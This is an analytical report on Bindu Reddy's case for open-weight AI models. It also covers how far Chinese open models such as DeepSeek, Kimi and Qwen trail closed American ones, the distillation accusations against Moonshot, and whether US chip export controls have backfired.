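# Bindu Reddy on open-source AI, China and DeepSeek

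## Who Bindu Reddy is and what Reddy has said about Chinese open models

Bindu Reddy is the chief executive and co-founder of Abacus.AI, a San Francisco company that sells access to AI models and to agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. She previously ran product for Google Apps, which included Docs, Slides and Blogger, according to *Bindu Reddy*, a profile by the machine-learning podcast TWIML. She then co-founded Post Intelligence, a deep-learning company for social media influencers that Uber bought. At Amazon Web Services she was general manager for "AI Verticals", and her organization launched Personalize and Forecast, two services that let companies build their own deep-learning models. About 192,000 accounts follow her on X.

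Reddy is also a vocal American advocate of open AI models. She broadly argues that Chinese labs give away models nearly as good as the best American ones while American labs keep theirs closed. If this continues, she argues, the world's developers will build on Chinese technology and the United States will lose its lead. A second argument, that US limits on selling chips to China have backfired, often appears alongside this one. Reddy's recorded statements support attributing the first argument to her much better than the second.

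### Some terms

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, and modify it, for example by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on examples of their choosing. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5, stays on its maker's computers, and customers can use it only through the maker's product or a paid interface. The main Chinese open-weight families in Reddy's argument are DeepSeek (from the company of the same name), Qwen (from Alibaba) and Kimi (from Moonshot AI).

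Strictly speaking, an "open source" model is released with everything an outsider needs to study and rebuild it. DeepSeek and Qwen don't meet that definition because their makers keep the training data private. Willison points out in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* that without the data, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model would insert backdoors into the code it writes. Reddy, like most of the press, still calls these models "open source".

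The frontier means the most capable models available at a given time, and compute means the processing power used to train or run a model. Chip export controls are the US rules, in place since October 2022, that limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The rules have expanded over time. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2025), the Biden administration proposed on 13 January 2025 to cap chip exports to other countries as well, so that China could not get American chips through them or rent the chips through cloud computing.

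### The record on X

Reddy's dislike of restrictions on open models predates the excitement about DeepSeek. SuperX's *Get live statistics and analysis of Bindu Reddy's profile on X* reproduces a post of 3 March 2024 that begins "India just kissed its future goodbye!" She complained that companies in India would now need government approval "for merely deploying a 7b open source model", a small model with seven billion parameters. On 25 December 2024 she wrote that skilled immigrants had helped build the leading American models. She said that technological innovation was the one thing in which the United States still ranked first, and that it would lose that rank if it threw those immigrants out.

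DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. It was the first model to publicly match o1, OpenAI's "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Eight days later, Ball (2025) wrote in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* that the AI community, at least judging by X, had talked about little else.

SuperX has no post by Reddy about DeepSeek, Qwen or chips, from January 2025 or any other time. This is weak evidence that she was silent, since SuperX shows only a couple of dozen of her roughly 17,600 posts, mostly the ones that drew the most likes and replies. Without such a post, the well-known arguments of those weeks can only be credited to the people who demonstrably made them. *Three takeaways from DeepSeek's big week*, a letter from the online-teaching company DeepLearning.AI, warned that if the US kept hindering open source, China would come to dominate this part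 of the AI supply chain. Reddy said almost the same a year later. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers in China were learning to do more with limited compute.

Reddy does not make the Brookings argument in any of her recorded statements. She does not mention chips or export controls in either of the two long pieces from early 2026 that set out her views. Opposing the controls would be consistent with her objections to licensing models, to closed labs and to barriers against skilled immigrants. But this is a guess, because a person could hold all three views and also think it wise to deny China the best chips.

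On 19 September 2025 Reddy wrote about immigration again, in a post that ended "TIME TO PANIC". Reddy argued that a new $100,000 fee on H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers, would make the US lose its technological dominance to India and China.

Reddy is usually optimistic about open models, but by late October 2025 the website AIGazine was reporting that she had voiced concern that open-source AI was losing ground to closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. She was responding to new results on LiveBench, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), where the best open model was nearly eight points behind the leader. AIGazine paraphrases her post without quoting it, so it is hard to judge how worried she was. The same article blames American restrictions on Nvidia's chips for slowing Chinese open models. That remark is AIGazine's, with no sign that it comes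 from Reddy, and it fits poorly with the claim that the controls backfire, since they were designed to leave Chinese labs short of compute.

A few months later, Reddy was no longer worried, or at least no longer led with the worry. KDnuggets' *Bindu Reddy*, a sponsored article from February 2026, quotes her as saying "Open Source Tsunami Is Real" and calling Kimi K2.5 the best open model in the world. She acknowledged "a considerable gap" between open and closed models but said "the trajectory is clear".

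### The GeekWire interview

Reddy makes the argument most fully in an interview with Tom White on the Seattle technology site GeekWire. According to a disclaimer at the end, GeekWire's newsroom and editorial staff had no part in making it. The introduction is promotional ("betting against her vision seems increasingly unwise"), and White asks friendly questions and never pushes back. The interview is undated but probably from early 2026, because Reddy speaks of 2026 as the current year and picks Kimi K2.5 as the best open model and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the best closed one, as in the KDnuggets article. Both pieces are good evidence of what Reddy wants people to hear from her, but weak evidence for most other purposes.

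Reddy argues that anyone can now download, for free, models much stronger than GPT-3, which by her account OpenAI once thought "too dangerous" to release, "and guess what? The sky hasn't fallen." (The model OpenAI is best known for holding back on those grounds is GPT-2, in 2019.) She tells White that she was at first sympathetic to worries about AI safety, but the predicted disasters did not arrive. So she sees no good reason for American labs to keep their models closed, and sees a disadvantage in doing so.

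A company that relies on a closed model has to accept its provider's prices, terms of service and strategy. With an open model, it can fine-tune, run everything on its own machines and learn where the model fails. Reddy compares closed models to the mobile app stores, where a few firms set the terms for everyone else. She therefore expects developers to drift towards open models, and the good ones come from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. If American labs stay closed while China gives its models away, she says, "we're essentially handing them the keys to global developer mindshare". Network effects would add to the shift, because as more people build on a model family, more tools and know-how collect around it, which gives other developers more reason to choose it.

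Reddy then argues that if the US falls behind China in AI, China will become the place where talented people want to go, the dollar will weaken as a reserve currency, venture capital and the stock market will suffer, and the US will no longer be the leading power. In the harsher KDnuggets version, the dollar stops being the reserve currency altogether, the venture capital and stock market "ecosystem" collapses, and China ends up as the sole superpower, with an automated military and economy. Throughout, she says American labs should release open models so that the world's developers build on American technology.

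The argument depends mostly on two of these steps. One is the claim that developers who use Chinese models become attached to China in some lasting way. But Reddy's own case for open weights is that they free the user from the maker. A firm that has downloaded Qwen keeps it whatever Alibaba does next, and can move to an American model when a better one appears, so it is much less tied to Alibaba than developers are to an app store. She could answer that habits and tools make it hard to switch even when no contract prevents it. This is probably what she means by network effects, but she does not spell it out.

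The other is the move from losing developers to falling behind in AI as a whole. A country could lose the market for free models while its companies still have the strongest models and earn most of the money. Reddy describes a situation close to this in the same interview. Asked which closed models she prefers, she calls Opus 4.5 her "go-to for tasks requiring the highest level of reasoning and reliability". In a post that KDnuggets quotes, she says she had "flirted with Kimi K2.5 and Qwen for a day" and gone back to Opus.

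She thinks this advantage is temporary. She told GeekWire that in six months, or around the summer of 2026, open models would likely match what Opus 4.5 could do at the time of the interview. Closed labs would also improve during those six months, so open models could meet her forecast and still be no closer to the frontier than before.

Reddy criticizes Opus most for its price. She says the world would have a thousand times more agents at work if Opus were cheaper, and that the most important benchmark in 2026 is the cost of completing a given task. This is a better argument for open models than the geopolitical one, and it holds even if they never catch up, because a somewhat worse but far cheaper model will win a lot of ordinary work.

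Reddy does not explain in the interview why an American lab would agree. She attributes closedness to timidity and short-sightedness, but a lab that gave away its best model would also give away much of what it sells, and she does not say who would then pay to train the next one. Her safety premise is shaky too. The absence of terrible consequences from models released in the last few years is real evidence about those models, but it is little evidence about stronger ones. "There has literally been no danger whatsoever!" she says in KDnuggets, in an article that elsewhere describes her as keenly aware of deepfakes and misinformation.

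### What Abacus.AI sells

Reddy's company makes money by offering customers a choice of models. Its page *Open-Source Generative AI* advertises ChatLLM, a product that gives customers more than 100 models for $10 a month, after a cheaper first month, including closed American ones such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Its agents switch between models from different makers for different parts of a job. When Reddy advises businesses in the GeekWire interview to diversify, with Kimi for coding agents, DeepSeek for everyday use and Qwen as a base for fine-tuning, she is describing her own product. By the time of the interview, the company had raised over $90 million from investors including Index Ventures and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

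Abacus.AI also builds directly on Chinese models. In September 2026 it announced three models built this way, called Smaug, in *Abacus.AI Launches the Smaug Line of Open-Weight Models*. Smaug Flash is a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash fine-tuned for agents that run for hours. Smaug Mini is based on Qwen3.8 27B and is small enough to run on a single graphics chip, and Smaug Agentic is based on the very large Kimi K3. The company trained all three on human-selected records of agents doing real tasks and on synthetic examples.

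The benefit of this varies a lot, going by the scores in *Open-Source Generative AI*. On LiveBench's agentic coding test, Smaug Flash scores 61.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 46.8. Smaug Agentic beats Kimi K3 by only 2.4 points, and Smaug Mini does slightly worse than the Qwen model it came from. Abacus.AI ran many of these tests itself, and some of the scores for the original models come from their makers, so small differences mean little. Even on the company's own figures, Kimi K3 could already do most of what Smaug Agentic can do.

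Abacus.AI is itself one of the developers Reddy's warning describes, an American firm that builds on Chinese models. This work gives her knowledge that most commentators lack. Her staff have studied the models closely and know, for instance, that DeepSeek V4 Flash tends to get stuck in long tasks with many tools. They have also measured political censorship. The original Qwen3.8 27B gave factual answers 44.9% of the time when asked about topics that are sensitive in China, while Smaug-Uncensored, an Abacus.AI version of it, did so 90.3% of the time. This suggests that a firm can train out much of the censorship, which bears on the fear that Chinese models will spread Chinese values.

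It also gives her an interest in having many good models to choose from, wherever they come from. Abacus.AI pays nothing to license open weights from China and can fall back on them if Anthropic or OpenAI raise their prices. A US ban on Chinese models would take away the base of the whole Smaug line. American open models of the same quality, which she is asking for, would suit the company just as well, perhaps better. She would still have something to sell if closed models stayed ahead.

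Abacus.AI also developed LiveBench, a test whose questions come from recent sources such as research papers and news articles. The questions are replaced often, which makes it less likely that the answers were in a model's training data. LiveBench marks answers against known correct ones instead of relying on the opinion of a person or another model. These are sensible precautions, but Abacus.AI helps run the test and also enters its own models in it. If AIGazine is right, Reddy used LiveBench in October 2025 to report bad news for the open models she champions, which is some reason to think she doesn't just pick numbers that suit her.

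None of this determines whether she is right. Other people with no stake in Smaug measure the gap between open and closed models. Running Abacus.AI gives her no special insight into export controls or the dollar.

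## How close Chinese open models are to the American frontier

Reddy's argument depends on the claim that Chinese open-weight models are nearly as good as the best closed American ones, and getting closer. The first part is about right. In December 2026 the best Chinese open model was roughly three months behind on general tests, though further behind in some fields. There is much less evidence that the gap is shrinking.

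### DeepSeek-R1

A reasoning model writes out its working, so it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI released a preview of the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, but hid the working from users. DeepSeek released R1, which showed users its working, on 20 January 2025.

DeepSeek started with its own ordinary language model, DeepSeek-V3, and trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. The model attempted each problem many times. An attempt earned a reward if the final answer was right and its working was between the correct markers, but the working was not graded. The algorithm, GRPO, compared attempts at the same problem. If four out of sixteen were right, training made those four a little more likely and the other twelve a little less likely. Over many rounds, the model began to think for longer and recheck its steps.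 Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *On DeepSeek's r1*, found this less surprising than DeepSeek's researchers did, because the text V3 had learned from is full of people solving problems that way.

This first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek started with a small set of worked examples, added a check that the model's reasoning stayed in one language, and later trained the model on other tasks such as creative writing. The computer scientist Sasha Rush summed up the method that worked as "just Guess and Check". DeepSeek also tried two more elaborate methods and reported that both had failed.

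DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. In its paper, DeepSeek described R1 as comparable to o1 on reasoning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a hard high-school math competition, and o1 scored 79.2%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, behind o1's 75.7%. R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much as o1 per token (a word or piece of a word).

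Early reviewers were impressed by R1, but not all of them agreed that it matched o1. Mowshowitz put it "a notch below o1" and further below o1 Pro, a much more expensive version. R1 did about as well as o1's preview version on PlanBench, a set of planning puzzles. It showed weaknesses in longer work, where one user complained that it kept "remembering" things the user had never told it. Several people thought o1 knew more about the world. DeepSeek had also not yet optimized R1 for software engineering.

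A later measurement supports the reviewers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between the first public availability of a closed model with an equal or higher score and the release of the open model's weights. The scores come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose Progress Index puts models from different years on one scale. By this method R1 was 130 days behind, which goes back to 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released the o1 preview. So on this index R1 had caught up with the preview but not with the finished o1.

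### From R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Nine months later, open models seemed to be slipping. The October 2025 results that worried Reddy came from LiveBench, a benchmark her own company helped create. GPT-5 at its high setting averaged 79.33, and the best open model, DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus in thinking mode, averaged 71.40, according to AIGazine, which speculated about "permanent closed-source dominance". But one table can't show a trend, and it is hard to know what an eight-point difference means. The gap was real but hardly permanent. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag that October at three months, or about 7 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

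Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights for 27 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot called it the first open model of roughly that size. The newsletter Handy AI lists its launch scores in *Model Drop*. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, K3 scored 88.3, between Claude Fable 5 at 84.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, K3 scored 67.5, behind Fable 5 at 70.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0. Moonshot ranked K3 third among the models it had tested, after those two.

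Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that such early results might overstate how reliably K3 did real work. Raschka puts the model 95 days behind at release, which is less flattering than Moonshot's ranking but still close. K3 was also not especially cheap. The Decoder reported that it cost about $0.94 per task, similar to GPT-5.6 Sol and about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8.

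Its successor, K3.1 Pro, came closer still. On 23 October Artificial Analysis scored it 55 on its Intelligence Index, a separate measure from the Progress Index. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53. Six weeks later K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anthropic, for one, had released Claude Fable 5.2 in the meantime.

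On 3 December, by Raschka's count, Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368. The Chinese open-weight model K3.1 Pro had 337, a score Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. So Reddy is right that the strongest open models are Chinese. But Chinese labs keep some strong models closed. Alibaba offers Qwen3.7-Max only through a paid interface, and it scores above the open Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in Epoch AI's 2026 data.

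By Raschka's measure, open models in late 2026 were about as close to the frontier as they had been more than two years before. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open model from July 2024, was 71 days behind at release. The lag was longer for R1, at 130 days, then shrank to 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro.

### Why "months behind" depends on the measure

Other groups have measured the same gap with other tests. Epoch AI updated its general figure in May 2026. Two studies looked only at cybersecurity skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. They are Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), written for Epoch, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions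 from those with secret questions.

| Measured by | Kind of test | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | general | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | general | 93 days |
| AISI, 2026 | cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
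| *How far behind are open models?* | private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. A lab can practice for a public benchmark or accidentally train on its questions, and a lab that wants attention for a free model has a strong reason to do well on the famous ones. This is probably part of why open models look worse on private tests. The LessWrong analysis also found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1, whereas Raschka places R1 further behind than K3.

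After an open model's release, its measured lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open one. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. All these figures compare open models with publicly available closed ones. Raschka points out that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the true lag is longer.

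A model several months behind the frontier can still be very capable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, the open Chinese model at the top of Barry's ranking, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. This is evidence against Reddy's view that open models have posed no danger.

### Reddy's six-month forecast

Reddy told GeekWire that open models would match Opus 4.5 in six months. She probably said this between 27 January 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, and 5 February, when Anthropic replaced Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, so the deadline falls around the start of August. A fair test is whether, by then, anyone could download a model that did at least as well as Opus 4.5 on a broad set of tests not run by the model's maker.

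On ECI, open models passed this test early. Epoch AI scores Opus 4.5 at 149.6 and Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, at 151.4. But each score has an error range several points wide, and K2.5 already had 148.4, so by this measure what Reddy was predicting had more or less happened. She evidently disagreed, since she still preferred Opus for her own work. A broad average like ECI can miss the reliability she was paying for.

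Kimi K3 is a more convincing match. If it was 95 days behind at release, no public closed model had reached its score before late April 2026. Opus 4.5 had been available since November 2025, so it must score lower on the same index. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 came out ahead even of Opus 4.8, three versions later. If Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as promised, Reddy's prediction came true about a week before her deadline.

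It was an easy forecast, though. Opus 4.5 was already two months old when she made the prediction, so she was giving open models about eight months after its release to catch up. At a steady lag of four months, they would have caught up in March.

Suppose the best closed model scores *f*(*t*) at time *t*, and open models follow *L* months behind, with a best score of *f*(*t* − *L*). Open models then catch up with every closed model *L* months after its release. But the gap, *f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − *L*), never closes as long as closed models keep improving, and it grows if their improvement speeds up.

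Something like this happened between late January and mid-June 2026. The best open score in Epoch's table rose from Kimi K2.5's 148.4 to GLM-5.2's 152.7, a clear improvement on Opus 4.5. The best closed score rose from GPT-5.2 Pro's 154.7 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3. The gap therefore grew from about 6 points to about 9, which is within the margin of error but is certainly no sign of convergence. Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November, about 24 points above Opus 4.5. That is roughly the distance on Epoch's scale between the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and Opus 4.5.

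How much this matters depends on the work. According to the newsletter Interconnects, a task becomes far cheaper once an open model can do it, while the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks". A company that needed Opus 4.5 for a job in January could probably use K3 for it in August, but one that always wants the strongest model would still be paying Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Did Moonshot copy Claude?

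A less flattering explanation of why Chinese labs stay so close is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lab sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. The technique is standard, and DeepSeek used it to make six small models from R1. American labs object when a rival distills their closed models without permission.

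On 22 July 2026, six days after K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, a senior White House technology official, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, according to Chow (2026) in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. The White House also said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House account, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House*. Outside researchers objected that there was no evidence for the distillation claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*.

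The lack of public evidence doesn't prove Moonshot innocent, but the release dates limit what it could have taken from Fable 5. Anthropic released that model on 9 June, 37 days before K3's launch. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, where they might have helped a good deal, but it is very unlikely to have built a model of 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch in five weeks. A model's answers also don't reveal how to design a new one, and Moonshot advertised a new architecture for K3 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. However, Moonshot could have distilled older Claude models for much longer.

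Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, says in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* that distillation explains some of the Chinese progress, and calls it a real problem that the US government should help the labs address. But Chan thinks K3 is too close to the best American models for distillation to be the only explanation, and also credits the talent and money going into Chinese AI. The small gap is weaker evidence than Chan suggests, because a lab that copied a recent model well would also end up close behind it. K3's higher score than Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench is harder to explain by imitation, if Moonshot's figures are accurate.

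If Chinese labs do depend heavily on distillation, Reddy's warning about developers still holds, because a developer who builds on K3 gets the same capabilities however Moonshot obtained them. Her expectation that the closed models' advantage is temporary would be less certain. Chinese labs would then rely on American companies continuing to sell access to their best models, and would catch up more slowly if those companies found a way to stop the copying. They also can't distill a model that only its maker can use so far, so they would need advances of their own to take the lead.

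## Whether chip export controls weaken America

The United States restricted chip sales to hold back Chinese AI, but by late 2026 the best Chinese open models were only about three months behind on general tests. Critics conclude that the controls failed, and some say they helped China. Reddy has not made this argument in any recorded statement.

The general argument is that Chinese engineers who can't buy enough good chips learn to get more out of the ones they have, and their methods spread to other Chinese labs. Chinese companies that can't count on Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, pay for homegrown replacements, and Nvidia loses the sales. By this argument, China ends up with efficient methods and plenty of its own chips, while the US gives up a market and its hold over Chinese AI.

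The Brookings commentary of January 2025 is the fullest early version of this argument. It said that the controls already leaked, through a black market and through Chinese companies renting chips in other countries, and objected more basically that "scarcity fosters innovation". It argued that the US would do better to outrun China by investing at home. In August, Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) put more weight on the later steps of the argument, warning that bans would push China to develop its own chips. Nvidia made a similar claim about one of its own banned chips. According to Tom's Hardware, it wrote on X that the ban hadn't slowed China and that America's "full-stack platform must remain the global standard". Reddy says something similar about open models, and Nvidia has at least as much to gain from the argument as Reddy does.

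### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

The main evidence is DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is built on. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $5.576 million.

This sum is only part of what V3 cost to develop. Gregory Allen argues at length for the controls in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report for the Washington think tank CSIS. He notes that the sum leaves out the hundreds of experiments before the final run, as DeepSeek's own paper made clear. It also leaves out salaries, R1's reinforcement learning and the cost of serving users. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers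 and owned about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which include the H800.

DeepSeek could buy H800s legally until October 2023. The first US rules, a year earlier, banned chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, which is how fast chips exchange data. Officials expected Nvidia to need years to design a compliant chip. But Nvidia could slow the interconnect of an existing chip, the A100, by blowing tiny fuses, and it produced the H800 by lightly re-engineering the H100. According to CSIS, the government knew by December 2022 that the rule wasn't working and took until the following October to fix it. Nvidia's sales to China that year exceeded $9 billion, though not all were of AI chips.

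So V3 is weak evidence about effective controls, because it shows what a good team could do with chips nearly as good as the best ones. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that if officials had acted faster, DeepSeek would have been left with the H20, a later chip for the Chinese market with 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100.

DeepSeek's run used 2,788,000 GPU-hours on 2,048 H800 chips, which works out to 1,361 hours, or about 57 days. On the same number of H20s, it would have taken 6.7 times as long, about 380 days. This estimate assumes that the H800 calculates as fast as the H100, that DeepSeek would have used the same share of each chip's speed, and that calculation speed determined how long the run took. The last assumption is the least certain, because the H20 has fast memory and would lose less time on steps that depend on it.

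More than a year is a severe delay for one training run, but DeepSeek could have avoided it by using more chips. With about 13,700 H20s, it would have finished in the same 57 days. SemiAnalysis credited DeepSeek with 30,000 H20s, enough to finish in less than a month. A rule that allowed only H20s would therefore have made V3 much more expensive but still possible to train. RAND seems to accept this, since it wanted the H20 banned too.

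### Whether scarcity made Chinese labs more efficient

It probably did, to some extent. The H800's weak point was its slow interconnect, and many of V3's improvements are well suited to getting around it. DeepSeek's engineers wrote instructions for the chips in a lower-level language than the one most AI researchers use, which is difficult and rarely attempted. CSIS grants that the backfire argument is "in one sense true" for this reason.

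But labs everywhere were already becoming more efficient. RAND reports that, for twelve years, better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. Those eighteen halvings reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 262,000, and most of them came before the controls existed.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that V3 was no better than the trend in training costs would predict. He guesses that costs fall about fourfold a year, so a model equal to the American ones of the previous year should have cost three to four times less to train. V3 was somewhat worse than those models, which he counts as another factor of two. An eightfold saving would then have been normal, and he doubts that DeepSeek achieved even that. Both factors are Amodei's own estimates, and he runs one of DeepSeek's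 competitors. Even if V3 was on trend, DeepSeek might have fallen short of it without the pressure of scarcity. Still, crediting the controls with the whole saving would read too much into the engineering evidence. They more likely affected which methods DeepSeek worked on than how much it saved.

RAND also replies that if less computing power drove better innovation, small startups would lead the field. This refutes a stronger claim than the one Brookings made. Brookings was describing skilled engineers who have a fair number of chips and want more.

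DeepSeek published its methods, so both countries benefit, and American labs can apply them to far more chips. If a new method doubles what every chip can do, a country with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective computing power. Amodei adds that labs use such savings to build smarter models instead of buying fewer chips. This is a good answer if the contest is over who has the strongest model. It is weaker for everyday work, where a Chinese lab only needs to become good enough and Reddy expects open models to win on price.

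### From the H20 to the November 2026 rule

American policy has changed direction several times since V3. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again a few months later, according to *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China*. On 13 January 2026 it began reviewing applications to sell the H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so the United States was now willing to license a better chip than the one it had banned in 2022.

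In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). By then Beijing was also restricting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for approval in November. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

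On 19 November a US rule took effect restricting how Chinese companies rent computing power, a loophole Brookings had pointed out almost two years earlier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Computing power counts as significant at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in the export rules. An H100 has a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the limit, far fewer than DeepSeek used for V3. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license. Because chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil could end up in China, the rule also requires licenses for sales to those countries,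 with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

The US still bans sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington enforced the new rule.

### Huawei's output

Even if the controls have pushed China into making its own chips, it has not yet made many. In early 2025 Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, depended on SMIC, a manufacturer that couldn't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. CSIS estimated that each silicon wafer held about 80 of the pieces that go into Huawei's Ascend chips, and that only about 16 of them worked fully. An Ascend 910C needs two, and a quarter of the 910Cs failed during assembly, which leaves about six finished chips per wafer. Huawei had also obtained more than two million pieces from TSMC, the Taiwanese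 company that makes Nvidia's chips, by ordering through shell companies.

A 2026 forecast suggests the gap in chip production is still very large. Feith (2026), who supports the controls, cited it in Senate testimony in June. Under that forecast, the US would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, that year, and Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. Even if Huawei made five times the upper figure, the US would make more than eight times as many as Huawei.

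The Chinese effort is making progress in software. Most AI programs rely on Nvidia's CUDA software, which makes it hard to switch to another company's chips. In early 2025 DeepSeek thought Huawei's alternative, CANN, was years from being usable. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* reports that DeepSeek later optimized its V4 model for CANN. Dossier is an opinion newsletter and not the best source for this, but if it is right, one of Nvidia's main advantages in China is weakening sooner than DeepSeek expected.

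It is harder to say how much of this the controls caused. The Chinese government set a goal of building a world-leading chip industry in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, years before the US restricted AI chips. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing held back the imports. This weakens the argument that selling China more chips would keep it dependent on American ones. Critics of the controls can plausibly reply that the bans led Beijing to distrust American suppliers, but if so, lifting the bans may no longer undo the damage.

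### Whether the controls slowed China

A fair test compares China's progress with what it would have been if Chinese labs could have bought any chip they wanted. Allen thinks China might already have been ahead by 2025 without the controls, since before they were imposed its leading firms were spending nearly as much on data centers as American firms. Nobody can check this, but leaders of Chinese labs say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Feith says leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have made similar complaints.

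In November 2026, Alibaba also warned investors that the new rule could affect its plans for data centers abroad, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026).

Amodei's account is a little different. He says that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies when it made V3. He says the controls would matter later, when the best models needed millions of chips, which he expected in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get that many by then, the US and its allies might be the only ones with the most powerful AI, at least for a while.

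The difference in chips did become very large, if Feith's figures are anywhere near right. But the best Chinese open models were about as close to the frontier in late 2026 as the best open models had been in mid-2024, which is awkward for defenders of the controls. Extra chips may help more with serving customers and running experiments than with raising a single model's scores, or American labs may have a larger lead in models they haven't released. Distillation may also have helped Chinese labs.

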